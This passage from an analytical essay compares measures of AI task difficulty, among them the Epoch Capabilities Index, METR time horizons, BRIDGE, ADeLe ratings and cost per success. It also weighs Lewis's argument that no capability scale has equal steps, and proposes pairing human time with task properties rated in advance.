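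### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. Each model has one capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

score = logistic(benchmark's slope × (model's capability − benchmark's difficulty))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Because the benchmarks overlap, they could compare two models that were never tested on the same one. The scale needs a fixed point, so they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy language benchmark, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4's capability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65.

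Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a short summary of the paper, points out that the index needs no new evaluations or user votes. The fit takes seconds. It also matches the scores fairly well, with an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But those scores were part of the fit, so this is weaker evidence than a correct prediction for a new benchmark. The exceptions follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses images.

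An outsider can't do much with a capability of 2.65. The current version of the index uses different units, in which GPT-5 has 150 and Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to Mantell and Stewart. To make the original numbers easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues converted them into METR's time horizons:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

This gives horizons of 3.8 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5, compared with METR's estimates of about 4 minutes and 2 hours 17 minutes. Ho and colleagues worked out the formula from about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, where it had an R² of 0.85. Most single benchmarks did worse, with a median of 0.62.

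That result is about models rather than tasks. Newer models have both higher capabilities and longer horizons, so almost any two measures of progress will correlate. The formula could work perfectly even if human time were useless for predicting which tasks in a new field a model will fail. The formula is also sensitive to small errors, since raising a model's capability by 0.1 lengthens its predicted horizon by 45%, and the top ten models in the paper were within about 0.2 of each other. Naam's comparison with internal horizons at OpenAI and Google relies on this kind of conversion.

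Epoch AI has since changed how it calculates the index. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says that the new version gives better-justified margins of error and allows direct comparisons between models. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, identifies a weakness in how it handles perfect scores. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so a fit based on log-odds has to replace it with a slightly lower score. The data can't determine which score to use, but the choice makes a big difference, since 99% has log-odds of 4.6 and 99.9% has log-odds of 6.9.

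METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, also uses an index, MCI, alongside time horizons. Like Epoch AI's index, it can rank models after they have been tested, but an employer with a new task would still need to know how hard that task is.

### Turning latent difficulty into hours

*BRIDGE* tries to make latent difficulty understandable by converting it into human time. Liu and colleagues first estimate the difficulty of every task from the models' results. They then fit a straight line on METR's 170 tasks, which have human times:

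log(human time) = constant + slope × latent difficulty

The line has an R² of 0.81, and human time increases by a factor of 2.26 for each unit of difficulty. *BRIDGE* uses the line to estimate human time for tasks that don't have one. If a new task is two units harder than a typical one-hour task, the estimate is about five hours.

An R² of 0.81 still leaves large errors because METR's tasks cover such a wide range of times. If those times are spread evenly over 17 doublings, the remaining error has a standard deviation of about 2.1 doublings, and about 80% of the estimates would fall within a factor of 6.7 of the recorded time. The guesses of METR's experts were more accurate, with 80% falling within a factor of four.

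Liu and colleagues checked *BRIDGE* on two benchmarks outside METR's suite. On SWE-bench Verified, its estimates rose with the human time bands and matched them better than estimates by Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which bunched the tasks too closely. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems, 92.3% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the first human solver's time, with an R² of 0.45.

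Those two Cybench figures are consistent only if the problems took fairly similar times. If both refer to the logarithms of the times and the errors follow a bell curve, the middle 80% of the problems covered only about a fourfold range. Giving every problem the same typical time would then have put about 81% of the estimates within a factor of two, so the 92.3% in *BRIDGE* would be an improvement of only about 11 percentage points.

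Both checks also involve programming or computer security, which are close to the tasks *BRIDGE* learned from. Liu and colleagues also applied it to GDPval but did not compare its estimates with the times that GDPval's professionals reported. That comparison would be a useful test, although *BRIDGE* used an AI judge instead of human experts to grade the models' work.

Results on computer-use tasks suggest that the calibration would not carry over. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks, while the later Claude Opus 4.8 had one of about 17 minutes on OSWorld 2.0. If Opus 4.8 completes a computer-use task half the time, *BRIDGE* would treat the task as equal in difficulty to a software task that takes a person 12 hours or more. The computer-use task takes a person only about 17 minutes, so the estimate would be too high by a factor of at least 40.

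The estimate might still be useful for saying that the task is as hard for AI as 12 hours of programming. But it would be wrong as an estimate of how long a person needs, and it would badly mislead an employer who compared it with a wage bill.

### Ratings made in advance

Human solve rates and expert ratings don't depend on any AI model, but in mathematics they have been uneven predictors of AI failure. Solve rates also take many more people to measure than solve times do. If half of all qualified people can solve a problem, it takes about 100 attempts to measure that rate to within 10 percentage points. If 80% can solve it, there is a 41% chance that four attempts will all succeed, making it look as if everybody can. Contests have enough attempts because thousands of people work on the same problem. Paying that many professionals to draw up the same building plan would be far too expensive,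 and most professionals finish their ordinary work, so solve rates would hardly distinguish one job from another.

Experts can rate a task in minutes, but a single rating combines many reasons why it might be hard. ADeLe, a method that Zhou and colleagues published in 2025, separates these reasons. A language model follows written rubrics to rate each question on 18 scales, including kinds of knowledge and reasoning. Another program then learns how each AI model's success depends on those ratings, and uses a new question's ratings to predict whether the model will answer it correctly.

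A contract question and a question about a folded box could each take a person ten minutes, even though the first might require a lot of legal knowledge and no spatial reasoning, and the second the opposite. Unlike human time or a single latent difficulty, ADeLe can predict that one model will fail the first question and another will fail the second.

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models on questions from 63 kinds of task. ADeLe's ratings predicted success better than programs that worked directly from the question text, especially on tasks and benchmarks missing from the training data. The other measures mostly lack this kind of evidence. But the test used benchmark questions, and a multi-day project with several files may be hard for reasons the ratings don't cover. The 18 ratings are also harder to explain to an outsider than a number of hours.

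### Messiness and ease of checking

Some properties make a task harder without making it longer. One example is messiness, which Kwa and colleagues scored in METR's software tasks. Each extra sign of it, such as vague instructions, lowered mean success by roughly 8%. If that means eight percentage points, a model with a 50% chance of success drops to 42%, a fall of 0.32 in log-odds. At METR's slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, one extra sign of messiness lowers success as much as making the task about 45% longer.

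Anyone can count these signs before a model tries the task. But the count gives every sign the same weight, so a missing instruction matters as much as having to coordinate with other people in real time. The right weights probably differ between fields. For example, vague instructions are normal for a designer but may prevent an accountant from starting.

Tasks should be rated separately on how easy they are to check. A model that can tell when a step is wrong can try again, which is a large part of why dozens of agents could write enormous formal proofs. Checking also matters in training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, but notes that other tasks may not have seen the same acceleration.

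This means that ease of checking can matter more over time. Two tasks might be equally hard for this year's models, but the one that is easier to check might become much easier by next year. Rating how easy tasks are to check could therefore help forecast progress as well as current success, whereas a latent difficulty estimated from today's models would be the same for both tasks.

### Measuring results directly

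Employers may not need a measure of difficulty if they can measure results. Win rates on GDPval and acceptance rates on the Remote Labor Index are easy to understand, but somebody has to run the model and grade its work first, and the rates apply only to similar work.

The cost of a successful result is closer to what an employer wants to know. If failed attempts can simply be repeated,

cost per success = (cost of one attempt + cost of checking it) / success rate

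Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for a design project, the median price on the Remote Labor Index. A model's attempt costs $5, and checking it takes 15 minutes of an employee's time, worth $15, so each attempt costs $20 in total. If 20% of attempts succeed, each success costs $20 / 0.2 = $100 on average, half the freelancer's price.

The formula assumes that every attempt at every project has the same chance of success. In METR's software data, repeated runs of a task usually all passed or all failed. If the model always succeeds on a fifth of the projects and never on the rest, retrying a failed project wastes money. The employer should try the model once and hire the freelancer if it fails, which costs $20 + 0.8 × $200 = $180 per project on average. The saving drops from 50% to 10%, although the success rate is still 20%.

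Knowing in advance which projects belong to the successful fifth would reduce the average cost to 0.2 × $20 + 0.8 × $200 = $164. So even an employer who cares only about money would benefit from a measure of difficulty that predicts success. In this example, a perfect measure would be worth $16 per project.

### Can any scale have equal steps?

These measures can be used to predict which tasks AI will fail, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that none of them can support claims about how fast AI is improving. To say that progress is accelerating, or that one model was a bigger leap than another, researchers need a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement. Lewis thinks no such scale exists for AI capability.

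If Alice gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and Bob gets 4, Alice is probably better at maths, but that doesn't mean she is 50% better. A test can rank two people even if it is only a rough guide to their ability, but scores must track ability almost exactly to measure the size of the gap between them.

Elo ratings, which chess players use, avoid this problem within a game because a given rating gap always means the same odds of winning. But those odds don't measure skill in general, since a chess engine that never loses to a person is not infinitely better at chess.

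The size of each step on the Epoch Capabilities Index depends on which curve is used to turn capability into benchmark scores. With an S-shaped logistic curve, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark with a slope of 1 takes one unit of capability, as does going from 73% to 88%. With a straight line, the first gain is about one and a half times as large as the second. Lewis notes that Ho and colleagues tried a straight line with cut-offs at the top and bottom, and that it fit the scores about as well as the logistic curve, with an R² of 0.868 compared with 0.864. We therefore can't tell from the data which steps are equal.

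Part of the acceleration measured in 2024 may also come from new benchmarks rather than faster progress, although Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Many of these newer benchmarks test reasoning, and they came out at about the same time as models trained to reason.

METR's time horizons also combine two kinds of task. The shortest tasks are single steps, while the longer ones require many steps in sequence, so a small difference in reliability per step becomes a large difference in success on the longer tasks. Lewis suggests that this makes the longer tasks better at distinguishing between models. It would also explain METR's odd finding that turning Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks into successes lowered its 50% horizon. A single curve can't fit both groups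 well, and removing the failures on short tasks lets it fit the longer tasks, where success falls more steeply.

Lewis's main objection to horizons is that human time itself may grow exponentially with difficulty. Somebody who knows their times tables can answer a multiplication question at once, while a hard university problem may take the same person weeks. If each equal step in difficulty multiplies human time by the same factor, steady progress by AI will produce exponential growth in horizons measured in hours. Taking hours literally also gives strange results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. In hours, the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

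Lewis considers economic measures the least bad option, because people already care about wages, prices and unemployment. But these measures are only loosely connected to time horizons. While the horizons METR measured grew from about one hour to five, its studies of AI's effect on programmers' productivity gave results from roughly −20% to +20%.

One reader of the essay argued that the index and the horizon express the same progress in different units, so a straight line on one and an exponential curve on the other don't conflict. Lewis agrees, but that doesn't settle which of them, if either, has equal steps. Another reader pointed out that temperature has no obviously correct scale either. Engineers choose a practical outcome and check whether their measurements predict it, and the same could work for AI. A third noted that extrapolating Anthropic's revenue would make it equal to the rest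 of the world's output in about three years, so forecasts based on money can be absurd too.

The engineer's approach seems the most useful. Lewis's argument is strong against claims about how much more capable a model has become, but much weaker against using human time to predict success, because a step in log-odds has a definite meaning. Researchers can run models on short and long tasks to check whether, for example, each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6. They don't have to decide whether each step represents an equal amount of intelligence.

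### Human time beside a second measure

The table compares the measures on the three tests.

| Measure | Predicts success on new tasks? | Available before any model tries? | Clear to an outsider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | Well in software, unevenly elsewhere | Yes | Yes |
| Latent difficulty | Only after other models have tried them | No | No |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Needs scores on the new benchmark first | No | No |
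| *BRIDGE* | Only after other models have tried them | No | Yes, but may be wrong outside software |
| Human solve rate or expert rating | Unevenly in mathematics | Yes | Yes |
| ADeLe ratings | Well on benchmark questions | Yes | Partly |
| Messiness | Adds to human time in software | Yes | Partly |
| Win rate, acceptance or cost | Only for similar work | No | Yes |

No measure does well on all three, but human time and rated properties could cover each other's weaknesses. Nguyen and Fithian already have the statistics for this. In their fit, a task's latent difficulty has three parts:

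latent difficulty = effect of human time + effect of the task's family + what is left over

The family effect captures whatever makes a group of similar tasks unusually hard or easy for their length. Researchers can't estimate it for a new family until models have tried some of that family's tasks. If they replaced it with properties that people can rate in advance, such as messiness, ease of checking and type of output, they could predict the difficulty of a task unlike any in the data.

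Even in software, completion time leaves a lot for a second measure to explain. In a comment on *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss's reanalysis of METR's data, a METR researcher compares estimates of the 80% horizon of a model that is probably Claude Opus 4.5. Moss's fit gives about 110 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length and 5 minutes for randomly chosen tasks, while METR's own figure is 42 minutes. The researcher doubts the 5-minute estimate, but if the true gap is anywhere near that large, knowing whether a task is unusually hard for its length matters more than knowing whether it takes 10 minutes or an hour.

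Human time is still worth keeping in the fit. Employers plan in hours, and Nguyen and Fithian consider the Epoch Capabilities Index less interpretable because it has no outside unit. ErnestScribbler found that software doubling times change little when the human times contain errors. When the fit includes both time and rated properties, the slope for time shows how much length matters among otherwise similar tasks, which is a fairer test than comparing restaurant bills with training programmes.

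A trial could start with a few hundred tasks from several professions. Researchers would time people on the tasks and have raters score the tasks' properties before any model attempted them. They would then fit the combined formula on some professions and predict the results in another. If human time improved those predictions, it would belong in the measure for that kind of work. If it didn't, reporting hours would still help employers plan, but it wouldn't help predict whether the model is likely to succeed.
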